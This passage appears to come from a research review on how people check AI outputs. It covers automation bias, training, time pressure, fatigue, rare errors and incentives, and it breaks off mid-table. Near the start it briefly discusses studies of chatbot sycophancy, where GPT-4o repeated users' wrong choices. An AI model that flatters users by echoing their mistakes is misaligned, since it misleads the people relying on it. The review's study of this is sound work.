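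The pupils were also not fully verifying answers, since Clerc and colleagues neither taught nor tested checking them against outside sources. A follow-up question can repair a vague answer, but the reply is not an independent check. ChatGPT assured Steven Schwartz that "Varghese" was a real case when it had invented it.

Teaching people to write better prompts may improve what the AI produces without improving the final decision. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, studied 60 adults with little experience of chatbots. The participants ranked items in imaginary survival scenarios, first alone and then after discussing them with GPT-4o. Partway through, they all watched a video about AI and sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. Some then learned general rules for prompting, while the others learned to leave their own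 assumptions out of a prompt and to ask for criticism and evidence.

GPT-4o was less likely to put a user's wrong choice in the same position in its own ranking if the user had taken the training against sycophancy. It still repeated wrong choices about as often as it did for the other group, and neither group's final rankings became significantly more accurate. Everyone took one of two courses, so the experiment cannot show how either compares with no training.

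An older experiment found a similar problem among skilled professionals. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a business problem designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. About 84% of the consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those with it. Consultants who were also trained in prompting did no better than those who had only the AI. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the finding about people still matters because noticing a wrong answer takes a different skill from getting a useful one out of a model.

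Participants' own accounts of a course can easily overstate what it achieved. In the French study, pupils' answers to a questionnaire about AI were almost unrelated to their final scores (a correlation of 0.01). *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports that adults trained by playing the part of a language model rated their AI literacy higher than a control group did, but the experiment was about resisting persuasion and doesn't show that they would catch more errors.

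### Doctors with 20 hours of training

The longest course in these experiments gave doctors 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed it for the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In the summer of 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. About 70% did, according to the medical digest NEJM Clinician. The researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the physicians.

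The physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). This gap is averaged over all six cases, but only three had planted errors, so it understates the gap on those three. If the two groups did equally well on the other cases, the gap on the three with errors was about 28 points.

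In this trial, 20 hours of training did not remove the harm from wrong advice. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial could not test whether untrained physicians would have done even worse.

The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can't separate two possible causes of the gap. Wrong advice may have led some physicians away from a diagnosis they would have reached alone, while others may have lacked the help that correct advice would have given them. In an earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, trained physicians in Pakistan scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without one, which suggests that this help can be large. The cases in the two trials may not have been equally hard, but the lack of correct advice could plausibly account for much of the 14-point gap.

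In the earlier trial, the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained physicians who used it, so they probably also ignored or changed a good deal of correct advice. A course that only made them more sceptical would have widened that gap.

In a reply to the trial with planted errors, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that wrong information from humans also misleads doctors. They argued that the aim should be calibrated trust, which means relying on advice as much as it deserves. The Greek teachers' deference to a colleague's wrong grade supports their first point. Calibration is a sensible aim for training, but a doctor who knows that a system is right 90% of the time still needs some way to tell which answers are wrong.

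Medical students seem to find it difficult to catch AI errors. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 of them a lecture on the abilities and limits of AI, followed by a case. The students ranked the possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and got worse for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did. They could apparently tell that the AI had changed their minds, but not whether the change was for the better. All the students heard the lecture, so the exercise cannot show what effect it had.

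A lecture or course takes place well before someone has to decide whether to accept an AI's answer. Some researchers have therefore tried to influence people as they make that decision, as in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians.

### Practice on real failures

Letting people see a system fail may make them check its output more than telling them it can fail. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 participants run a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Some saw the aid make wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that it could be wrong. Those who had seen it fail later looked up more of the information they needed to verify its diagnoses. However, their checking remained incomplete, and they could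 still follow a wrong diagnosis.

People also adjust to the errors of current AI systems. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, had 577 people make diagrams with an AI that failed 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. The more errors people saw, the less they used it. But failures on easy diagrams did not reduce their use significantly more than failures on hard ones, even though failing at an easy task might seem a worse sign. Seeing failures can lower someone's overall reliance on a system without teaching them which outputs to doubt. To learn that, they probably need to judge individual outputs and find out which of their judgements were wrong.

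Who does the judging during practice may also matter. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people for four weeks as they judged whether news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake. In each session they discussed some items with GPT-4o, which searched the web for evidence and tried to persuade them of the right answer. They then judged new items alone.

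Participants' accuracy rose by 21% on average with the chatbot's help. When they judged new items alone after the conversations, their accuracy was 15.3% lower in week 4 than at the start. Their accuracy before each session's conversation did not change significantly over the month, so they had gained no lasting skill. The study had no comparison group that practised without the chatbot, so it is hard to say whether the chatbot caused the decline or people grew tired of the task.

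The study tested fact-checking conversations rather than a course in checking, but it gives reason to doubt that people learn to find errors by watching an AI find them. The chatbot gathered the evidence and made the argument, so the participants did little of the work they would later have to do by themselves.

### Choosing and testing a course

A course that trains people to catch AI errors should be judged on how they handle correct outputs as well as wrong ones. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports that misleading AI advice cut non-experts' accuracy on an art task from 51.2% to 34.0%. The people who best resisted the misleading advice tended to do worse when the AI was right (a correlation of −0.42). A course built around a test containing only errors would train others to respond to AI as these people did. The pattern was weaker among professionals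 doing a dermatology task, perhaps because they could draw on their knowledge and not just a general attitude to AI.

The effect of training may also fade. Clerc and colleagues waited two days before testing their pupils, and several of the other experiments tested people in the same session as the training. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes teaching people about AI by exposing them to its failures, as some programmes against misinformation expose people to weakened examples of misinformation. The protection from those programmes starts to weaken after about 13 days without a refresher. The paper calls for a trial that randomly assigns people to this teaching, plain instruction or no teaching, and later observes how they use AI in practice.

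Until results from such trials are available, the best-supported choice is practice in which people judge real outputs, some of them wrong, and then learn which ones they misjudged. The evidence is thin and comes mainly from one school and a small experiment from 2008, but both measured what people did rather than how much they felt they had learned. A plain warning is worth adding because it takes almost no effort, though it will help mostly with errors people can already recognize. Explanatory texts and lessons in prompting have much weaker support as protection against wrong answers. Employers should also expect some errors to get through after any of these measures, as happened at law firms that had trained their lawyers and still filed invented citations.

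## What do time pressure, fatigue and rare errors do to checking?

Trained reviewers often work through a queue of outputs, most of them correct. Time pressure, fatigue and the rarity of errors could each lower the share of errors they catch, even when they know what to look for. Experiments support this most clearly for rare errors. The results for time pressure are mixed, and much of the research on fatigue concerns tasks quite unlike reading an AI's draft.

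### Time pressure

Pathologists estimate what share of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, partly because a genetic test can miss a mutation when the sample contains too little tumour DNA. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to make this estimate for 20 images. The experts first worked alone. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with predictions from an image-recognition model that the researchers had trained. The model made substantial errors on about half of the images. In each round, a 10-second countdown ran for half of the images.

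The researchers counted how often an expert working alone put a sample on the correct side of 25% tumour cells, a cut-off for one kind of genetic test, but then moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong prediction from the model. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates both with and without the countdown. Time pressure therefore did not make wrong acceptances more frequent, but it may have made them more severe. These estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. That comparison rests on only 38 estimates, and the researchers did not test whether chance could explain it. Nobody repeated the task alone, so some experts might have changed sides on a second look without any AI.

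There is better evidence that the countdown made the experts rely more on the model in general. The researchers measured reliance as

reliance = |second estimate − first estimate| ÷ (|second estimate − AI's prediction| + |second estimate − first estimate|)

A value of 0 means that the expert ignored the prediction, and 1 means that the expert adopted it. The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference.

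Time pressure did lead people to wrongly accept AI recommendations more often in a larger experiment. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) gave 316 people logic puzzles in which they used a set of rules to choose a medicine for a sick alien. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a valid but second-best one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants worked for 20 minutes without a timer. Others had a timer with a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle. It turned red when the time ran out, but they could carry on.

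Among people who saw the recommendation immediately, the timer raised over-reliance from 41% to 59%. Over-reliance here includes accepting the second-best medicine, so not every case was an outright error. Among people who had to answer before seeing the recommendation, over-reliance rose from 36% to 44%, which could easily be due to chance. It did not rise in a group that received a random mix of the two kinds of help and no help.

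With the timer, people who saw the AI's recommendation straight away took 41 seconds per puzzle instead of 76, and their average score fell only from 0.77 to 0.74. A manager who looked only at speed and accuracy would probably have welcomed that result. Hurried people accepted more bad advice, but most of the advice was good. Among people who had no AI, the average score fell much more, from 0.66 to 0.51.

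Whether people see the AI's answer before or after giving their own may explain some of the disagreement between experiments. Swaroop and colleagues describe earlier work by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first and usually relied on the AI less when they had less time to reconsider after seeing its recommendation. Hurried people may tend to keep the first answer they have, whether it is the AI's or their own. But *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) fits this idea poorly, because its participants also answered before seeing the advice, yet the paper attributes their lower accuracy under time pressure to greater reliance on the AI.

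These experiments showed participants every item, but at work, people in a hurry can also skip the check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), AI users described putting finishing the task ahead of understanding how the AI had produced its output when time was short. One user would check only a few functions of the code an AI agent had written before moving on. Some users also deliberately checked less when little was at stake.

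### Fatigue

During the Second World War, radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on shift. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem by asking Royal Air Force observers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after about 30 minutes, and he recommended half-hour shifts for work that needs constant vigilance. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) recount this history and note that it still influences rules on breaks, such as limits on how long airport staff can look at X-ray images of baggage without a pause.

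A reviewer can reread an AI's draft, whereas an observer who looks away from Mackworth's clock at the wrong moment misses the jump. Even in tasks that resemble Mackworth's, vigilance does not always decline, and the review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reports that the decline depends heavily on how demanding the task is.

The closest evidence on text is mixed. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), people judged whether short pieces of news were fake, and their accuracy on fake ones fell from 71.2% in the first ten judgements to 60.9% in judgements 21 to 30. The analysis did not account for people who dropped out, and the paper describes the result as exploratory. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges tried to tell which of two texts a person had written with AI help, and they got neither better nor worse over a session. Neither experiment asked people to check a draft against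 evidence. So although it is well established that attention declines when people watch displays, these results do not establish that it declines when they check AI text.

The largest study of how catch rate changes over a working session comes from breast screening in England. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analysed the decisions of 360 experts who read mammograms from more than a million women. The readers had no AI, but their task resembles checking because they searched for something rare in material that stays on the screen. The researchers followed each reader through up to 200 mammograms after a break of at least 20 minutes. Between the first mammogram and the 200th, the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, and the time per mammogram fell from about 74 seconds to 55. The share of cancers they found did not fall significantly. The pattern was the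 same when the researchers counted only breaks of more than eight hours, in effect following readers through a working day.

The study leaves more room for a decline than its conclusion suggests. It estimates that the odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 with every five further mammograms (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 100 mammograms this compounds to

0.998²⁰ ≈ 0.96

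or a fall of about 4%. A Norwegian study of 148 radiologists found a fall of 5% over the same number and reported it as statistically significant. The two results look contradictory but are almost the same size. By the 200th mammogram, the English interval allows anything from a fall of about 21% to a rise of about 3%.

Readers in both countries also raised fewer false alarms as they went on. In Norway, false alarms fell by 19% over the first 100 mammograms, far more than the number of cancers found did. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers became more reluctant to recall women (a higher c in signal detection theory) and searched each image for less time, but did not become worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue (d′ stayed about the same). Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, warn that many vigilance experiments cannot separate changes in c from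 changes in d′, because they measure only how many targets people detect.

The English readers also chose when to take a break, so they could stop when they felt tired. The study shows that people can keep going for a long time when they control their own pace, but it doesn't show whether they could if an employer set the pace.

### Rare errors and better models

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for weapons in an artificial baggage-screening task. When half of the bags contained a target, people missed 7% of the targets. When only 1% did, they missed 30%, according to a later study, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Prevalence is the share of items that contain a target, and the tendency to miss more targets when they are rare is called the prevalence effect.

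Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, describe three possible causes of the effect. People may stop searching sooner because they usually find nothing. They may demand stronger evidence before calling something a target. Or their attention may be less drawn to the features a target would have.

As an AI model improves, the errors its reviewers are looking for become rarer. Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, tested whether people then catch a smaller share of them. They asked 208 people whether images contained a T among similar L shapes. A simulated model drew a box around the supposed T and was right on 50% to 95% of the images, depending on the group.

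People gave more correct answers when the model was more accurate, but they were worse at noticing one easy kind of error, a box drawn around an L in an image with no T. Almost everyone noticed these errors when the model was often wrong, but significantly fewer people did in the group whose model was 95% accurate than in the group whose model was 50% accurate. This result is fragile because each person in the 95% group saw only two such errors. In a follow-up with 587 people and models that were 70%, 80% or 90% accurate, people noticed fewer of these errors as accuracy rose, but chance could explain the trend.

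When the model missed a T, people found it less than 70% of the time, regardless of the model's accuracy, whereas people working without a model found about 74% of the Ts. The absence of a box seems to have discouraged people from searching, as with the breast-screening readers who overlooked cancers that the AI had not marked.

The direct evidence that better AI lowers the catch rate is therefore suggestive, while the evidence that people miss rare targets is strong. Suppose a new model cuts the error rate from 5% to 1%, and the reviewer's catch rate falls from 60% to 40% as a result. The table applies the formula for escaped errors to this example and some variations, using illustrative rates and 1,000 outputs in each case.

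| Error rate | Catch rate | Wrong outputs | Errors caught | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 1% | 60% | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 1% | 40% | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 1% | 0% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 4% | 40% | 40 | 16 | 24 |

Escaped errors fall from 20 to 6 even though the reviewer catches a smaller share of them. If the catch rate had stayed at 60%, the better model would have cut escaped errors by 16, to 4, so the reviewer's decline adds back only 2. Even if the reviewer caught nothing, fewer errors would escape than before, because the new model makes only 10 in total. But if the error rate had fallen only to 4% and the catch rate had still dropped to 40%, 24 errors would have escaped, more than the original 20.

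Total harm also depends on how much work the AI does and how serious its remaining errors are. An organisation that responded to the better model by producing four times as many outputs would let through 24 errors instead of 20. The reviewer also now reads 250 outputs for each error caught, up from about 33, so an employer might reasonably ask whether those hours would prevent more harm elsewhere.

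Some of the fall in the catch rate may be sensible. Under the standard rule for setting a threshold, a reviewer should flag less readily when errors are rarer, because a larger share of the flags will be false alarms. Suppose the reviewer in the earlier worked example, with a d′ of 2.0, had the best criterion, 0.75, for work in which 5% of outputs were wrong. If the stakes stay the same and only 1% are wrong, the best criterion rises to about 1.6. The reviewer then catches only about 28% of the errors but flags about 0.5% of the correct outputs instead of 4%. A low catch rate therefore doesn't prove carelessness, though the greater harm from a missed error in a hospital or a court would justify a lower threshold.

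### Are these limits beyond training?

People often miss rare targets even when they know the targets are rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students learned to recognise cancerous white blood cells in images. Before each block of images, the students were told what share would be cancerous. When the share was 10%, they missed 51% of the cancerous cells. Professional training doesn't remove this tendency to miss rare targets, known as the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that radiologists and airport security officers show it too.

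Attempts to make people search more thoroughly have often failed. Becker and colleagues list several, including a forced delay before the response and an eye tracker that showed people which parts of the image they had not looked at. Telling reviewers to slow down, or disabling the "approve" button for a few seconds, may therefore help little.

Practice with frequent targets seems to help. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a T among L shapes in 250 images, only 10% of which contained one. Halfway through, about half of the students practiced on 50 extra images, half of which contained a T, and were told after each image whether it had contained one. They found more of the rare Ts than in a comparable block without the extra practice, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Mixing in extra images with known targets, as seeded errors, worked about as well.

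A later experiment in the same paper found that the benefit depended on how often the practice images contained the kind of target people later had to find. Practice on invented citations might therefore do little to help a lawyer notice a real case that does not support the argument. The researchers also found signs that practice works by making targets seem more common, so the benefit could fade once the reviewer returns to long runs of correct outputs. They could not tell whether it does, because they measured the benefit only within a single session.

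Practice can also make people flag more items without telling good from bad any better. In a field experiment with 290 people who label medical images online, Epping and colleagues mixed in images that came with feedback. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the other images. When they made up 50% of the feedback images instead of 20%, people missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports the same pattern in the original experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, where only one of seven remedies, a burst of frequent targets, improved detection, and it also increased false alarms.

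Experience may offer some protection against time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues sorted the experts in their pathology study into four bands, from less than five years of experience to more than 15. Each step up in experience was associated with a fall of about 0.06 in reliance on the model, as large as the rise caused by the countdown. But the researchers could not assign experience at random, and they did not report whether the countdown affected experienced people less.

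People can also keep hurrying after time pressure ends. In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. Over-reliance was not significantly higher with the timer, apparently because people who had worked with it kept up their faster pace once it was gone. If reviewers at work behave the same way, a quiet week after a busy one may not restore careful checking.

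Repeated practice on realistic errors might therefore help reviewers with these limits, though a single lesson about rare errors is unlikely to overcome them. But practice can't give reviewers enough time when outputs arrive faster than anyone can check them.

### Rest, pacing and workload

Breaks reduce the decline of attention in many laboratory experiments, though not all. Results from real workplaces are less clear. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a study at an international airport in which some baggage screeners worked for 20 minutes at a time, while others could stop when they liked, up to a limit of an hour. The two groups detected about the same share of simulated threats. Those who could choose when to stop also reported feeling more engaged.

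Breaks can also increase false alarms. When the breast-screening readers returned after 20 minutes or more, their recall rate rose again, but they did not find significantly more cancers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore recommend that experts choose the length of their own sessions and work with few interruptions. This advice suits people who read at their own speed, and the researchers caution against assuming that it applies to other tasks.

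The pace of the work may matter more than the length of the session. In the airport study, detection declined over time when images arrived at a high rate, but showed little sign of decline at low or medium rates. In another experiment, cited by Swaroop and colleagues, Rastogi and colleagues found that people with more time to decide relied more on their own knowledge and less on the AI's recommendation. More time seems to help people who can use it to reason about an answer, but a forced delay did not help people searching for rare targets.

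These results support limiting how many outputs a reviewer has to check per hour, although none of the studies tested such a limit on people who check AI drafts. An employer could set the limit by measuring how long a proper check takes. If it takes six minutes, a reviewer can check at most 70 outputs in seven hours, and someone with 140 to approve has to spend only three minutes on each or leave half unread.

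A workload cap also limits how much time an organisation can save by using AI. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, Patrick Hall of the George Washington University School of Business imagines an AI that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then spends 11 hours verifying them. He argues that businesses are tempted to report the three minutes and leave out the hours of checking.

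## Do incentives, accountability and workplace norms make people check?

A cap on workload gives reviewers time to check, but they may still fail to do so, as Peter LoDuca did with the Avianca filing. An employer can try to change this by paying for accuracy, making reviewers answer for their decisions, or changing workplace norms. Researchers have run experiments on payment and accountability, but the evidence on workplace norms is less direct.

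### Paying people to be right

A reviewer who cannot confirm an AI's answer should be willing to say so instead of approving it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone was asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. Some could also get an answer from Step 3.5 Flash, a StepFun model that got almost all of these questions wrong. The researchers wanted wrong answers because following a model that is usually right can be sensible, so it isn't clear evidence of deference.

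In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, compared with 6% and 3% for people with AI. The last three experiments also offered some participants ten cents for each right answer, took away ten cents for each wrong one, and paid nothing for declining. The fourth and fifth added a reminder of the payment beside every question. In the fifth, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

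| Experiment | Payment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across these three experiments, unpaid people with AI were right 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for unpaid people working alone. Some of the people with AI must have got questions wrong that they would have got right by themselves.

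Payment raised accuracy among people with AI by five to seven percentage points, but they still did about half as well as paid people without it. Part of the gain may have come from asking the AI less often. In the fourth experiment, paid participants asked it about 4.5 of the six questions, and unpaid participants asked it about 5.3. In the fifth, participants could not avoid the AI's answer, but payment still improved their accuracy, so it must also have led some of them to overrule the AI.

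Under this payment rule, answering pays on average only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. Paid participants with AI in the fifth experiment answered 93% of the questions and got 14% right, which works out at a loss of about 39 cents over the six questions. Those without AI would have lost about 4 cents. People with AI probably kept answering because they believed the answers. In the third experiment, paid participants with AI rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average, compared with 37.7 for those without. Someone that confident has a good financial reason to answer and little reason to check.

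Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changed people's willingness to use their own judgement, not their ability to use it. The partial recovery when people were paid supports this, although the sums were small and the researchers did not record whether anyone looked up answers elsewhere. They also did not test what happens when the AI is usually right, as it is in most jobs. Newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, often answered all but the hardest of the six questions correctly. The error rate is therefore specific to one model and an unusual set of questions, but the finding about how people treat a confident wrong answer does not depend on that model.

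### Payment with feedback

Payment had a larger effect in an experiment where participants also learned whether their answers were right. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three main experiments and a small online replication, together covering 1,372 people and 9,593 puzzle attempts. The puzzles came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer and a right answer that takes more thought. Participants could consult GPT-4o, which followed hidden instructions to give either the right answer or the tempting one, with a short explanation.

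In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, those with access to the chatbot opened it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed right answers 92.7% of the time and wrong ones 79.8% of the time. The second figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. People without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with AI solved 71.0% when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones, so a faulty chatbot lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points.

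The third experiment had 450 participants. Just over half earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had solved it. The others got neither payment nor feedback. Everyone also solved one puzzle without the chatbot. The first two rows of the table cover only puzzles on which people opened the chatbot.

| Measure | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
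|---|---|---|
| Rejected the AI's answer when it was wrong | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Rejected the AI's answer when it was right | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |

People who received payment and feedback rejected more wrong answers and fewer right ones. If each rejection counts as a flag, d′, which measures how well they told right answers from wrong ones, rose from about 0.3 to 1.2, while c, which measures their reluctance to flag, fell only from about 1.0 to 0.8. The short text about ChatGPT in Puppart and Aru's experiment did not improve people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

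However, people given payment and feedback also did much better without the chatbot, so they were probably thinking harder about the puzzles in general. Compared with solving a puzzle alone, seeing a wrong chatbot answer lowered scores by about 12 points without payment and feedback and about 19 points with them. The difference between those two drops is uncertain because the figures for working alone come from one puzzle per person, but there is no sign that payment and feedback made the drop smaller. People still followed most of the wrong answers they saw.

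Because the same people received both the money and the feedback, the experiment cannot show which helped. Marcoccia and colleagues got smaller gains from payment alone, which suggests that feedback mattered, though the two tasks were very different. Workers rarely get feedback this quickly. People may not discover a misread scan for months, or an error in an internal report at all. To get a similar effect, an employer would probably have to audit some approved outputs and tell reviewers what they missed.

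Shaw and Nave also tested a 30-second limit per puzzle on 485 people. The limit lowered accuracy but did not significantly change how well people distinguished right advice from wrong, which adds to the mixed evidence on time pressure. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw cautions that the experiments used structured puzzles under controlled conditions and do not fully describe how people use AI.

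### When flagging an error means more work

Participants in those experiments could reject the AI's answer by typing a different one. At work, rejecting a draft often means redoing part of it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied the effect of this extra work with 2,784 crowd workers, who checked greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. The researchers told the workers that an AI had extracted the figures, but had prepared them by hand to imitate errors that language models make on this task.

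Each worker checked ten figures. The first three were either all correct or all wrong, to test whether first impressions mattered. Only the other seven counted towards the results, and four of them were wrong. Some workers only had to flag a figure as wrong, while others also had to type the correct value. Separately, half the workers could win a £0.75 bonus, on top of their £1.95 payment, if they were among the most accurate 10%. The researchers assigned all these conditions at random.

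Workers who had to type a correction missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. They were slightly more accurate overall (68% against 66%), but this difference disappeared in an analysis that adjusted for age, sex, attitudes and time spent. The extra work seems mainly to have made them less willing to flag a figure. It may also have prevented some false alarms because people who looked for the correct value found that the AI's figure was right.

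Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on how much harm a missed error would do. For a figure that investors will rely on, a few needless flags would probably do less harm than one wrong number. Beck and colleagues suggest having one person judge an output and another fix it, but they did not test this arrangement.

The bonus for finishing in the top 10% made no meaningful difference. Few workers could expect to earn it, and spotting many of the errors they missed required knowledge that a bonus couldn't give them. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or emissions category, but only 31% of errors that required applying the reporting rules, even though a summary of the rules was on the screen.

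In Beck's study, starting with three wrong figures did not make workers more careful later, though some may not have noticed the errors. But in the 2008 experiment by Bahner and colleagues, people who had watched an aid fail in training checked it more.

The strongest predictor of performance was a worker's attitude to AI. A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with less favourable attitudes caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also flagged more of the correct figures. Suspicion helped because more than half of the scored figures were wrong. If only 5% had been wrong, it could easily have made these workers less accurate, as happened with the more suspicious tutors in the experiment by Chen and colleagues.

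Similarly, Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more followed more of its wrong answers. Neither team could assign attitudes at random, so these results do not show that making staff more sceptical would improve their checking. They do give employers a reason not to leave all the reviewing to the people most enthusiastic about the tool.

### Answerable for accuracy or for speed

Psychologists studied accountability for automated decisions long before chatbots, mostly in aviation. Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes a simulated flight in which students tracked a moving target while watching gauges and a map. An automated aid announced events and recommended responses. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

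Students who used the aid followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. They also missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while students without it missed only 0.18 of the same events. The students who used the aid thought it was right about 82% of the time when it was right 94% of the time, so blind trust in the aid does not explain these errors well.

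In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether people make fewer errors with automated aids when they expect to answer for their performance. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. Students who were accountable for response time did not show the same improvement. If the result carries over to AI drafts, reviewers should have to answer for the errors they miss, not just for late reports.

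The effect was weaker among professionals. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in highly automated cockpits and made some of them accountable for their performance. Making pilots accountable did not significantly change the results. Looking back at the data, however, the researchers found that pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation and made fewer errors.

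That comparison relies on self-report, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Airline pilots are already responsible for passengers in their daily work, so an experimenter's request to justify a simulated flight may have made them feel little more accountable. Other professionals who already feel responsible for their work, such as doctors, might respond in the same way.

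Telling people that they are responsible for a decision is even less effective at making them check. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, asked people to choose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Some people read that the system could make errors, others read that they were responsible for the decision, and the rest read only general information. Those who read about errors checked more of the underlying information, but those who read about their responsibility did not. Checking seems to have helped, since people who checked more also chose more suitable applicants.

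The students in Skitka's experiment expected someone to ask them about their decisions, whereas the people choosing applicants only read a statement. A job description or law that names a reviewer as responsible may have as little effect as that statement if nobody asks the reviewer how they reached a particular decision. *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, argues that a person can be responsible on paper while relying heavily on the machine in practice.

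### Targets, checking time and reporting errors

Reviewers also learn what matters from their targets and from how managers react when work is late. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, treats the organisation as one of three influences on automation bias, along with the user and the technical design.

Descriptions of people at work suggest that many put speed first. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experienced developers who supervise coding agents take shortcuts for efficiency, such as trusting an agent's plan to show what it will do and assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. Some users in *Looks Fine to Me* also put finishing a task ahead of understanding it, by their own account. Neither source shows how many errors these shortcuts let through, or whether managers' targets led people to take them.

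An output target works much like accountability for speed, and a simple calculation suggests why it can defeat a threat of punishment. Suppose a proper check takes six minutes and the reviewer has a quota to meet, so that those minutes cost the reviewer $2 in lost pay. Checking then pays off for the reviewer only if

e × s × q × penalty > cost of the check

As before, e is the error rate and s is the catch rate, while q is the chance that someone traces an escaped error back to the reviewer. The penalty is what the reviewer loses when that happens. The table uses illustrative values and a catch rate of 60%.

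| Share of outputs wrong | Chance of tracing an escaped error | Cost of the check to the reviewer | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | $2 | about $670 |
| 1% | 10% | $2 | about $3,300 |
| 5% | 50% | $2 | about $130 |
| 5% | 10% | $0.20 | about $67 |

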